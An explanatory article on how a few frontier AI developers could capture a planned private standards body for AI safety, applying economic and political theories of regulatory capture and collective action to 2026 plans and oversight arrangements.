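# Capture of AI self-regulatory and licensing bodies by a few frontier developers

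## Self-regulatory and licensing bodies, and what it means to capture one

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry, which at least partly runs and pays for it. A licensing body grants the permission a person or company needs to practise a trade or release a product. Critics speak of regulatory capture when such a body comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense. Economists and political scientists have long studied capture, and it became a practical concern for artificial intelligence in September 2026. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). All three are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. By the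 end of the month, they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA, a provisional name) by early 2027, which would set their own safety standards with no government overseeing it (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Four forms, and who can overrule each

A voluntary forum is a group whose members agree on good practice and follow it for as long as they choose. The AI example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), which proposes a stronger body, notes that the forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Outsiders cannot overrule a forum except through antitrust law, and members can leave whenever they want.

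A private standards body writes technical standards that gain force when someone else adopts them, such as a government that refers to them in a law. The European Union's AI Act leaves its technical standards to private bodies, which Thomas notes are made up mostly of industry participants. A government that adopts a standard can later drop it or write its own, but it does not control the committee that writes it. Under the September plans, SAFA would be a private standards body.

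A supervised SRO is also private, but a government agency must approve its rules and penalties and can overturn them. The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' SRO, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Large rule changes require public comment and SEC approval, while minor ones take effect immediately but can be reversed by the SEC within 60 days. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. Thomas wants the same arrangement for AI, with a new agency making the final decisions. US constitutional law also favors government oversight, because the private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress may hand government power to private parties.

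A government licensing body is an agency, so courts can strike down its decisions and the legislature can rewrite its mandate. In the United States, a White House office also reviews important rules. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, credit these checks, compulsory public comment and the press with keeping the worst forms of capture out of most American agencies. Private bodies can also hold licensing power. A US brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so membership works as a licence.

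### Five powers

A firm can steer a body without formally controlling it. Five powers determine most of what these bodies do.

The membership boundary determines which firms a body's rules bind and which may vote on them. Thomas would set it by computing power, revenue and research spending, to include the leading laboratories and exempt newcomers. SAFA's planners had not settled their boundary in September. 李's Chinese account of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) would probably fall outside the first round of assessment. A capable enough model could still come under the standards later. Some people in the industry worried that those developers would struggle to get a say in the standards.

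The makeup of a self-regulatory body's board matters more when the body has fewer members. The SEC requires that a majority of FINRA's directors be independent of the industry. The AI body Thomas proposes would have perhaps a dozen members, each with a board seat, plus independent directors approved by the supervising agency. He does not specify what proportion of the directors would be independent.

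Thomas would temporarily assign research and safety staff from the laboratories to the committees that write audit rules, since they know things that outsiders do not. He would also let minor changes take effect immediately, and he counts updates to testing benchmarks as minor. That seems too lenient, because a rule against releasing a model above some danger threshold is only as strict as the benchmark that measures the danger. Anyone allowed to adjust the benchmark can loosen the rule without changing its text.

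Testing and enforcement depend on what the tester may see and what follows from a failure. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Its chief executive had promised "employee-like access" two months before. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researcher Sydney Von Arx's complaints that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. One of the groups, Apollo Research, had to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who was not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other people. OpenAI currently sets the terms of its own assessment,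 though the arrangement may well improve.

Funding is the last of the five. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator funded by fees, seems to have courted fee-paying institutions before 2008 by promising lax supervision. A tax-funded agency can instead be short of money. The US government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An agency that small will tend to rely on the expertise of the companies whose models it examines.

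### Capture, strong and weak

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This is narrower than everyday usage, which often applies the word to any rule an industry likes. Under this definition, a single bad decision isn't enough to show capture, and capture can occur without bribery. By extension, a private rule-making body is captured when the firms it regulates persistently divert it from the public interest to their own.

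"Public interest" is hard to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one workable standard for an American agency is the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. A body that companies set up for themselves has no statute behind it, so its critics have to propose a standard and defend it. They also cannot point to an earlier time when the body was free of industry control. The concept of capture still applies. George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 article shaped the modern theory, thought that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and have it designed for their benefit from the start.

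Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when it reduces the good that regulation does but the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would do better with no regulation at all, or with a complete replacement. Moss and Carpenter put this as simple arithmetic. Let B be the benefit of a set of rules, K their cost and C the loss that capture causes, and let η be the least net benefit that makes rules worth having. Capture is strong once

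B − K − C < η,

that is, once C exceeds B − K − η. Suppose η is zero. Rules worth 10 that cost 4 can lose anything up to 6 and remain worth keeping. Rules worth 5 that cost 4 can lose only 1. Strength therefore depends on how good the rules were to begin with as well as on how hard the firms pushed, and quite limited meddling can ruin a marginal scheme.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Their evidence comes mostly from US federal agencies, which are overseen by courts and Congress and must take public comment, so it gives little reason to think strong capture would be rare in a private body with none of these checks.

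How harmful a captured body seems also depends on what it is compared with. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission, he wrote, satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected it to protect the railroads against harsher legislation. A nominal commission does little harm compared with no regulation, but it could leave the public much worse off than the law Congress might otherwise have passed.

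### What it takes to prove it

Scholars have quoted Olney's letter for decades as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss object that it records a prediction by one interested man, and is no evidence of what the commission went on to do. They ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- an account of the public interest definite enough that somebody could show it to be wrong;
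- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An outcome that pleases an industry does not by itself meet any of these criteria. Every regulation shifts money between groups, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. For example, once large US textile mills had paid to comply with limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier against newcomers. He may be right, but the mills could also have stopped because federal laws are hard to change, or because the public liked the rule.

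The Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band is a clearer example of a decision mistaken for capture. Later writers attributed it to established stations protecting their frequencies. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found no evidence of improper pressure. They also found that every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision.

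Industry influence does not prove capture either. Regulators of a complicated industry need information that only the industry has, and the political scientist Nolan McCarty has argued that rules that favor the industry for that reason may still be better than a ban or no rules. Firms and the public can also want the same thing.

This standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, since firms seldom write down an intention to defeat the public interest. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct US airline regulator, the nearest thing to a full demonstration of capture, but even there they find proof of intent and action elusive. Capture cannot be shown at a body like SAFA, which had issued no rules when its plans became public. In advance, anyone can examine only the body's exposure to capture, meaning who would hold the five powers and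 who could overrule the result.

### Weak rules, and rules that burden rivals

Firms may capture a regulator to get rules too weak to protect the public, or to leave good rules unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They may also seek rules that burden their competitors, which is entry-barrier capture, the kind that worried Stigler. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture has been more common in recent decades. Deregulation, the usual advice, doesn't suit corrosive capture because removing the rules would give the firms what they wanted.

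People who worry about capture in AI disagree about whether it would lead to too little regulation or too much. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts, who mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that over-emphasised some goals. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to state rules, fears excessive regulation. It applies Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which a self-interested industry and a sincere moral movement campaign for the same restriction. In its account, safety advocates are the Baptists and big developers are the bootleggers, who gain because compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and newcomers.

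Frontier developers certainly have a motive to shut out rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months and usually cost less. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in the article, thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held" but still sees a conflict of interest. Under the strict definition of capture, firms must knowingly push regulation away from the public interest, so a developer that honestly believes in the strict rules it profits from has not captured its regulator. R Street counts the result as capture regardless. The disagreement matters more for blame than for design, because a rule that shuts out rivals and adds no safety is bad whatever its sponsors believed. A body can also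 be too hard on rivals and too easy on incumbents at the same time, by requiring an expensive test that the incumbents know their own models will pass.

Either a whole industry or only its largest firms may capture a regulatory body. An industry can unite more easily behind lighter rules, which save every firm money, than behind barriers that help some firms and hurt others. The largest firms are more likely to seek barriers. AI companies were visibly divided in 2026. According to 李, a White House plan for a joint public-private regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sought a framework with the government. The remedy depends on which firms are trying to capture the body. Giving smaller developers votes would check the largest ones, but it would not protect the public if developers of every size wanted weaker tests.

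### Capture through shared outlook

Regulators may also favour an industry because they have come to share the worldview of the people in it. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture and attributes it to people's tendency to favour positions held by those they regard as their own kind, those of higher status, and those in their social circle. Much of his evidence comes from laboratory games. In one experiment, participants sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to their own group. In another, the experimenters labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and the stars then received better offers in a bargaining game.

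Kwak's main case is US financial regulation before the 2007–2009 crisis. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of the financial agencies registered as lobbyists, so regulators and lobbyists were often the same people at different stages of a career. When officials setting up a new consumer bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, one of its executives introduced himself to a man he thought was one of them. "No, I'm one of you," replied the man, who worked for the institution's regular regulator.

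Kwak acknowledges that it is much harder to show that such sympathies change decisions. Bank deregulation had respectable economic arguments behind it, and an official who accepted them may simply have found them convincing. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) offers what he considers a smoking gun. The head of the SEC team investigating Goldman Sachs over a mortgage deal wrote an email that treated defendants in securities cases as generally good people who had made one mistake. A colleague who wanted to pursue senior executives lost the argument. Yet Kwak grants that the SEC might have lost that broader case in court, so sympathy is only one of several possible explanations. Carpenter and Moss would apply the same test to cultural capture as to every other kind, requiring evidence that firms set out to shape opinion for their own benefit and that the public lost as a result.

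The evidence in AI policy is weaker still. Experts named cultural capture through status in 7 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted, but that count reflects their impressions and does not measure any effect. Kwak expects these pressures to matter most where the questions are technical and the agency has limited capacity, and frontier AI fits that description well. If laboratory staff write the audit rules on secondment, as Thomas proposes, they will already share the laboratories' point of view. The usual test for an independent governor is that the board member has no material business tie to a member firm, which does not exclude former colleagues or old friends of the firm's staff.

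## Theory: why a few firms organise and a large public does not

Capture requires somebody to draft proposals, sit on committees, pay for studies and talk to officials, and under the strict definition the firms must do this on purpose. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why a few firms do this work while a large public rarely does. Most later theories of capture either build on his argument or try to correct it.

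### Olson's argument

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it together, even when they are all rational and agree on the goal and how to reach it. Social scientists had previously assumed that they would, much as one person acts on a private interest.

His reason is that a favourable rule is a collective good, meaning that once some members of a group have won it, nobody can keep the rest from enjoying it. A property tax rebate goes to every owner, including those who never lobbied for it, so each owner would like the others to do the lobbying. In a large group, one person's contribution also makes no visible difference, so nobody reacts when that person does nothing. Because everyone has the same reason not to contribute, the group may get no rebate, although each member would gladly have paid a fair share for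 it.

A member will still act alone if its own gain exceeds the full cost. Let V_g be the value of the rule to the whole group, V_i its value to member i, and C the cost of winning it. Member i comes out ahead by paying for everything when V_i > C. If F_i stands for the member's share of the group's gain, V_i / V_g, the same condition reads

F_i > C / V_g.

A firm that would get a quarter of its industry's gain will thus fund an entire campaign if the campaign costs less than that share.

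A privileged group, in Olson's terms, has at least one member who gains enough to act alone, so it will probably get the rule it wants even without any organisation. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them stops contributing. Olson thought theory could not settle whether such a group would cooperate. A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. It will not act unless someone supplies selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments for individuals that depend on whether they contribute.

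Olson's account of the American Farm Bureau Federation illustrates selective incentives. Farmers who joined in its early years got priority access to government-paid advisers who taught better farming, and by 1921 the federation had 466,000 members. Officials then limited how far the advisers could favour members. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though the federation was winning more for farmers in Congress than before. A long farm depression must also have reduced membership, but the decline counts against the idea that people join a lobby because it succeeds.

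Small groups also tend to spend less on a campaign than the group as a whole would want, because each member counts only its own share of the benefit. The largest member tends to pay most of the cost while the others free-ride, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. About 5 per cent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers, a US business lobby, supplied half its money. Even so, being small helps a group organise. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

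Olson observed that single industries obtained tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole failed to stop welfare legislation and progressive taxation because it is a latent group like any other. By the same logic, the handful of frontier developers should lobby effectively, while the thousands of companies that build products on other firms' models should struggle to do so.

He also distinguished benefits that members can share freely from benefits they must divide. A lobby for a tax cut welcomes new members, since they take nothing from the others and may help pay for the lobbying. Firms that want to keep prices up would rather have fewer firms in the market, because they compete for the same sales. This distinction applies to the two kinds of capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. Frontier developers can share the benefit of a weak safety test freely, so they should welcome help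 from anyone who wants one. A barrier to entry loses its value as more firms get inside, so they should want to keep the number of firms small.

### Five developers and eight billion people

Suppose that a weak safety rule would be worth $2 billion to each of five frontier developers, and that winning it would cost $100 million in lobbying, research and staff time. The rule would cost each of the world's eight billion people $10, through extra risk or worse products. These figures are invented, but the argument does not depend much on them.

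The five firms together gain $10 billion, split equally, and the campaign costs $100 million, or one hundredth of that gain. Each firm's one-fifth share is twenty times the minimum that Olson's condition requires. Any one firm could pay for the whole campaign, even if its four competitors paid nothing, and still come out $1.9 billion ahead.

The public loses $80 billion, eight times what the firms gain. If defeating the rule also costs $100 million, an equal share would be 1.25 cents a person, to save each person $10. But collecting 1.25 cents from each of eight billion people would cost at least as much as it raised, and anyone who refused to pay would still get the benefit. A person acting alone would have to spend $100 million to save $10, which misses Olson's condition by a factor of ten million.

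If an hour spent writing to officials raised the chance of defeating the rule by one in a million, which is a generous estimate, the expected benefit would be $80,000 to humanity but only a thousandth of a cent to the letter writer. A selfish person would not spend the hour, or even the few minutes needed to find out that the rule existed.

Any number of equal firms below a hundred would still form a privileged group, because with a hundred firms each one's share of the same $10 billion would exactly equal the cost of the campaign. That cost matters more than the number of firms. If the campaign cost $3 billion, none of the five firms would act alone. Together they would still gain $7 billion after paying for it, but they would have to agree on who pays. Olson points out that a group already organised for some other purpose has met much of the cost of reaching such an agreement. A standards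 body such as SAFA, whose members already meet, pool staff and share bills, would make joint lobbying cheaper even if nobody had set it up for that.

A privileged group can also fail if each of the five firms holds back in the hope that another will pay. Olson grants this possibility but doubts that firms would keep making the mistake for long.

### Industries as buyers of regulation

Olson explains who will organise but says less about what they organise to get. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* treats regulation as something industries buy from political parties with votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and jobs. An industry may seek cash, control over the entry of new firms, measures against substitute products or in favour of complementary ones, and price-fixing.

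A cash subsidy would attract new firms to share it. Stigler used this to explain why US oil refiners had sought limits on imports instead. By his figures, the limits cost the public $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have served the industry as well. He proposed as a general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and interstate trucking, where the number of licensed truckers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 17,000 in 1955 while freight grew enormously.

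His best evidence concerns the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads feared trucks most on short journeys, and limits were stricter in states where the average rail haul was short. Limits were looser where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. Together these three factors accounted for half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected railroads more openly. They allowed a truck that served a single railroad station to carry 14,000 pounds, but limited one that served two or more stations, and so competed with the railroad, to 7,000.

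Stigler's statistics on occupational licensing are much weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities. Across 11 occupations, fewer than half of his estimates were statistically significant, though all nine of those had the sign he expected. The two factors explained a third of the variation in timing for veterinarians and less than 1 per cent for embalmers. However, he found that members of licensed occupations worked less often for business employers than members of unlicensed ones did. This fits his theory, because an employer that hires many people in one trade has much more reason to oppose a licence that would raise their pay than a customer who needs a barber once a month does.

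He was also more cautious about organisation than his reputation suggests. He wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and he called it only a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries can put more into a campaign. He did not hedge his claim that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, and an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

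Even in Stigler's account, industries do not get everything they want from regulation. Regulatory procedure is slow and costly, powerful outsiders get a hearing, and small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import programme, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent.

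Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, turned this kind of limit into a model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator sets a price p so as to win as much political support as possible. Support M rises with the industry's profit π and falls with the price that consumers pay. Profit depends on price, π = f(p), and reaches its peak at the monopoly price. The regulator raises the price until the support lost among consumers just equals the support gained from the industry:

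−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) · f′(p).

The left side is positive, so f′(p) must be positive too, and profit would still rise if the regulator set a slightly higher price. Near the monopoly price, another small increase adds almost nothing to the firms' profit but still annoys every consumer. A regulator who wants to keep the job will therefore set a price below the one the industry asks for, and an industry that started as a monopoly may lose from regulation.

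The same reasoning applies to safety tests if relaxing them works the same way. Dropping the most expensive test saves developers a great deal, while dropping the last cheap one saves them little and leaves the body with nothing to show the public. A captured body is therefore likely to keep some visible rules, so an observer could infer little from their existence about whether capture had occurred.

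Peltzman later softened Stigler's claim further. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large, established firms, which can bear its costs more easily than small ones.

Congress later deregulated Stigler's leading examples, over the objections of organised firms and unions. It freed airlines from most controls on entry and fares in 1978 and did much the same for trucking in 1980. Peltzman (1989) revisited the theory after these events in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*. His main explanation was that the gains from regulation had shrunk as costs rose, which left firms less to defend. That is plausible for airlines but harder to believe of trucking, where Stigler had counted more than 5,000 applications for new permits a year, which suggests the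 permits were valuable.

### Competition between pressure groups

An industry with a strong lobby may face opponents with a stronger one. Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, models two groups, one that seeks a subsidy and one that would pay for it. Each spends on political pressure, and the outcome depends on how much pressure each produces relative to the other. Free riding in one group therefore matters only relative to free riding in the other, so a badly organised industry can win if its opponents are worse organised.

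Becker's main addition is the effect of deadweight cost, the amount by which most subsidies cost the losers more than they bring the winners. As this cost grows, the winners get less for each dollar the losers pay, so the winners have less reason to lobby and the losers have more reason to resist. Becker's theory therefore predicts that governments will favour the less wasteful ways of helping powerful groups, and that they will correct market failures fairly often, since those who gain from a correction can spend more on lobbying than those who lose.

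The hypothetical AI rule costs the public $80 billion and gives the firms $10 billion, so it wastes $70 billion. In Becker's model, waste on that scale should provoke strong resistance, but only from people who can produce political pressure. If the eight billion people who lose produce almost none, doubling the waste would add very little resistance. The model is most reassuring when the losers include a large party with its own lobbyists, such as insurers or big corporate customers.

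Evidence for this kind of contest is mixed. Ando, in *Do interest groups compete?*, studied pressure over which species the US government should add to its endangered list. The groups responded to their own costs and benefits, as Becker assumes, but the data did not support the further idea that they respond strategically to one another's pressure. If that holds elsewhere, heavy pressure from industry will not by itself prompt opposing groups to push back.

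Free riding may also depend on what a group's members know about each other. Lefebvre and Martimort (2019), in *When Olson Meets Dahl*, show that it arises when members keep their preferences private, and that it weakens the group's influence. Five developers know one another's products and plans fairly well, whereas members of the public don't know how much the others would give up for a stricter test.

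### Capture through information

The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built their model around the regulator knowing less than the firm, which the models above do not require. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), a firm answers to an agency, which answers to Congress. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress does not. The agency sometimes finds out, and can then either report the truth or pretend that it found nothing.

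An efficient firm wants the agency to hide its efficiency from Congress. If Congress does not know, it must offer terms that even an inefficient firm could accept, and an efficient firm makes an easy profit by accepting them. This profit, Φ, is the most the firm would pay for the agency's silence. The payment can take forms other than cash. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, friendships, help from elected officials whom the firm supports, and refraining from public criticism of the agency.

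Favours of this kind cost the firm more than they are worth to officials. If the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give officials one dollar of value, it can offer them at most Φ / (1 + λ). Congress can therefore keep the agency honest by paying it a bonus of that size whenever it reports that the firm is efficient. With Φ at $100 million and λ at 1, the bonus would be $50 million. Anything that makes favours more expensive, such as a ban on taking jobs with the regulated firm, raises λ and lowers the bonus Congress must pay.

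Bonuses cost money, so Congress also reduces Φ by offering terms under which the firm gains less from secrecy. In the model, these terms reimburse more of the firm's actual costs, which gives it less incentive to cut them. Protection against capture therefore leaves the public with somewhat worse regulation. Where the government can do without the firm, the threat of capture also makes shutting down an inefficient firm more attractive.

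A less obvious result is that a group that benefits from concealment has more power over the agency than one that benefits from disclosure, even if both care equally and are equally well organised. This is because a group can influence the agency only by getting it to hide information. Environmentalists who want less output can end up as "objective accomplices" of the firm, because Congress orders less output when it is uninformed. Consumers who want more output have no such influence, because they benefit from disclosure.

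AI testing fits this part of the model well. A developer whose model has failed a dangerous-capability test gains if the tester withholds the result, while the people the model endangers gain if the tester reports it. The developer only needs the tester to leave something out, which is hard to detect from outside. OpenAI's embedded assessors could not read internal messages, which suggests an even simpler route, in which the tester never learns the fact. Laffont and Tirole do not cover that case, because they take the agency's chance of finding out as given.

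Laffont and Tirole's remedies need someone above the agency who wants it to be honest. They assume a Congress that maximises public welfare, and admit that this is an oversimplification. For a supervised SRO, the supervising agency could fill that role if it had not been captured too. SAFA, as its founders described it in September 2026, would have nobody in that role.

### Wilson's table, and where an AI safety rule belongs

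The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that economists had generalised from one kind of politics. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) he sorted policies by whether people expect the costs and the benefits to fall on a few parties or on many.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: organised sides fight, and neither wins for good | Client politics: a small group gains at the expense of people who hardly notice |
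| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the rule passes only if someone rouses the public | Majoritarian politics: no organised group dominates, and broad opinion decides |

Stigler's theory describes client politics. A weak AI rule is also an example, since a few developers gain and everyone else bears a small extra risk. A strict rule that made frontier developers pass demanding tests before release would be entrepreneurial politics, because a few firms would bear the costs and everybody would share the benefits. Olson's theory implies that such a rule should almost never pass.

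Many AI safety rules fit more than one pattern of costs and benefits. A testing requirement that raises rivals' costs gives the largest developers a concentrated benefit and places a concentrated burden on smaller firms and developers of open-weight models. This is interest-group politics, in which both the benefits and the burdens are concentrated. The split among AI companies over the White House plan for a joint regulator looks like an example.

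A rule can also move from entrepreneurial to client politics after it passes. Parliaments and newspapers may follow the fight over whether to require tests, but far fewer people will follow the revision of a testing benchmark two years later, although the firms' stake may be as large as before. This shift seems to be the most likely path to corrosive capture at a body that begins with good rules.

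### When large groups win

Diffuse interests win more often than a strict reading of Olson allows. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States adopted major laws on clean air, clean water and car safety, all of which imposed heavy costs on well-organised industries to benefit a scattered public. Wilson attributes such wins to policy entrepreneurs, who bring an issue to public attention, often by exposing a scandal or seizing on a crisis, and put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety. He attacked the industry's designs in a 1965 book, and General Motors hired detectives to look into his private life. The company's president apologised before a Senate committee, and Congress passed a car safety law in 1966.

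The entrepreneur solves Olson's problem by doing the work on everyone's behalf, for the sake of reputation, office or conviction. This makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can predict when someone like Nader will appear, though it is easy to identify such a person in hindsight. Entrepreneurs also tend to move on to other issues, while the regulated firms stay involved.

Patrons are more dependable. Walker (1983), in *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, found that many American citizen groups owed their start to foundations, wealthy individuals or the government. A donor can give $20 million to a safety group without collecting any money from the public. In Olson's terms, a donor who cares enough to pay the whole cost turns a latent group into a privileged one, though Olson said his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic organisations. The public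 then depends on the donor to judge what the public's interest is.

Ordinary people are also less selfish than the theory assumes. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom called Olson's claim the "zero contribution thesis". In laboratory games where players can keep their money or put it into a common pot, they typically begin by contributing about half. Contributions then tend to fall over repeated rounds, though seldom to zero. These experiments refute the strict form of the thesis, but they are a poor guide to how eight billion people would behave, because the players sit in small groups, know the rules and can see what their money does.

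Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray raise a more technical objection in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). In their model, groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The result depends on how fast the burden of effort rises for each member. If it rises at least as fast as the square of effort, a larger group has at least as good a chance as a smaller one, even when the prize is money that the winners must divide. If it rises more slowly, the larger group can still do better, provided enough of the prize is a benefit that members can share without dividing it. Many people who each do a little can beat a few who each do a lot, because each additional unit of effort is harder for a person than the last.

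The invented AI rule shows how much this depends on the first bit of effort being easy to make. With quadratic costs that are the same for a person as for a firm, Esteban and Ray's model gives the public a 74 per cent chance of defeating the five developers. Each firm spends effort worth about $39 million, while each member of the public spends about a ten-billionth of a dollar, or roughly one dollar for all of humanity. No real person can make an effort that small, because learning that the rule exists takes minutes, and anyone who will not spend those minutes contributes nothing. Olson had stressed this kind of start-up cost. The theorem is sound and overturns the general claim that small groups must win, but it applies best where taking part requires almost no effort, as in a vote on a subject that people already follow.

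Gunnar Trumbull, in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), disputes that organisation is the main difficulty. He studied consumer credit, retailing, pharmaceuticals and farming in several rich countries and found that weakly organised interests often won. He argues that legitimacy matters most. Legislators distrust an industry that plainly speaks for its own profits, so it must tie its case to a wider public purpose, which diffuse interests can do more easily. Diffuse interests win by forming what he calls legitimacy coalitions with activists, regulators or even parts of industry, around a story such as protection from harm or wider access to a product.

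Applied to AI, Trumbull's argument can favour either the public or the frontier developers. Protection from catastrophe is a clearly legitimate purpose, and it is primarily the public's interest. But frontier developers can adopt it too, and a rule that serves them will sound more legitimate coming from a safety body than from a trade association. Trumbull's cases also come from countries where consumers could vote legislators out. A private standards body faces no election, so how much it needs legitimacy depends on how likely a government is to step in.

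### What the theory predicts, and what it leaves open

The theory makes several testable predictions about a private AI body. One or two of the largest developers should willingly pay much more than an equal share of its costs. Members of the public should rarely take part in its proceedings except through organisations that a patron funds. Firms should put more effort into influencing obscure technical provisions than headline rules, and more into influencing what testers may see and publish than what counts as a pass. Strict rules, if they come at all, should come soon after a frightening incident and weaken as attention fades.

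Whether a captured body would be too lax or too hard on newcomers depends on which firms control it and how they make their money, so the theory alone does not predict it. A firm that comments extensively in every consultation may still change nothing, because officials had already made up their minds or because its rivals argued the opposite.

The largest gap may be in the theory's treatment of the firms' interests. The example assumes that a weak rule is worth $2 billion to a developer. But a serious accident at one company could bring lawsuits, bans and public hostility down on all of them, and a developer that takes this risk seriously may want strict rules for its competitors and accept them for itself. Olson's logic would then work in the public's favour, since a few firms could organise to obtain a safety rule that the public wants but cannot organise to get. The firms would still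 lack a reason to support rules as strict as the public would want, because a firm can lose no more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would cause other people far greater losses.

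## Theory: what changes when the firms are few and the affected public is the whole world

Olson's argument is about who will bear the expense of lobbying for a rule. A few firms that agree on something, such as how strictly to test their models, must also keep to the agreement, and any one of them may gain by cheating while the others comply. The number of firms is central to economists' standard model of when such agreements last.

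### How long an agreement lasts

Suppose that n identical firms sell the same product and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. The firms agree on a high price and share a total profit of π in each period, so each earns π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. Keeping the agreement is worth

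(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)],

and breaking it is worth π. A firm therefore keeps the agreement as long as

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three firms need a discount factor of at least 0.667 to sustain the agreement, while three thousand firms, roughly as many as belong to FINRA, need at least 0.9997. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, three firms could sustain it even if they took eight years to notice a cheat and retaliate, but three thousand would have to do so within two and a half days.

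The same arithmetic applies to any agreement that its members are tempted to break. Developers might agree that none of them will run an expensive safety test, so that none can win cautious customers by advertising one. They might instead agree that all of them will run it, although a developer that skipped it could release its model months ahead of the rest. Either agreement is easier to keep when there are few firms, but this probably matters more for the agreement to run the test, because breaking it saves money. A developer that breaks the agreement not to test has to pay for the test, and profits only if customers or governments reward extra safety, so that agreement may last without any threat of retaliation.

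AI also differs from the model in ways that make a strict agreement harder to keep. Rivals can see a price cut, but they may not notice a skipped test unless some organization inspects the work. Firms may also doubt that they will get a chance to punish a rival that breaks the agreement. If the probability that one of the developers gains a permanent lead in each period is q, the effective discount factor falls from δ to (1 − q)δ. Even if the firms did not discount the future, three firms would abandon the agreement once q exceeded one third, and five firms would do so once it exceeded one fifth. When the condition holds, an agreement could last, but the firms may never reach one.

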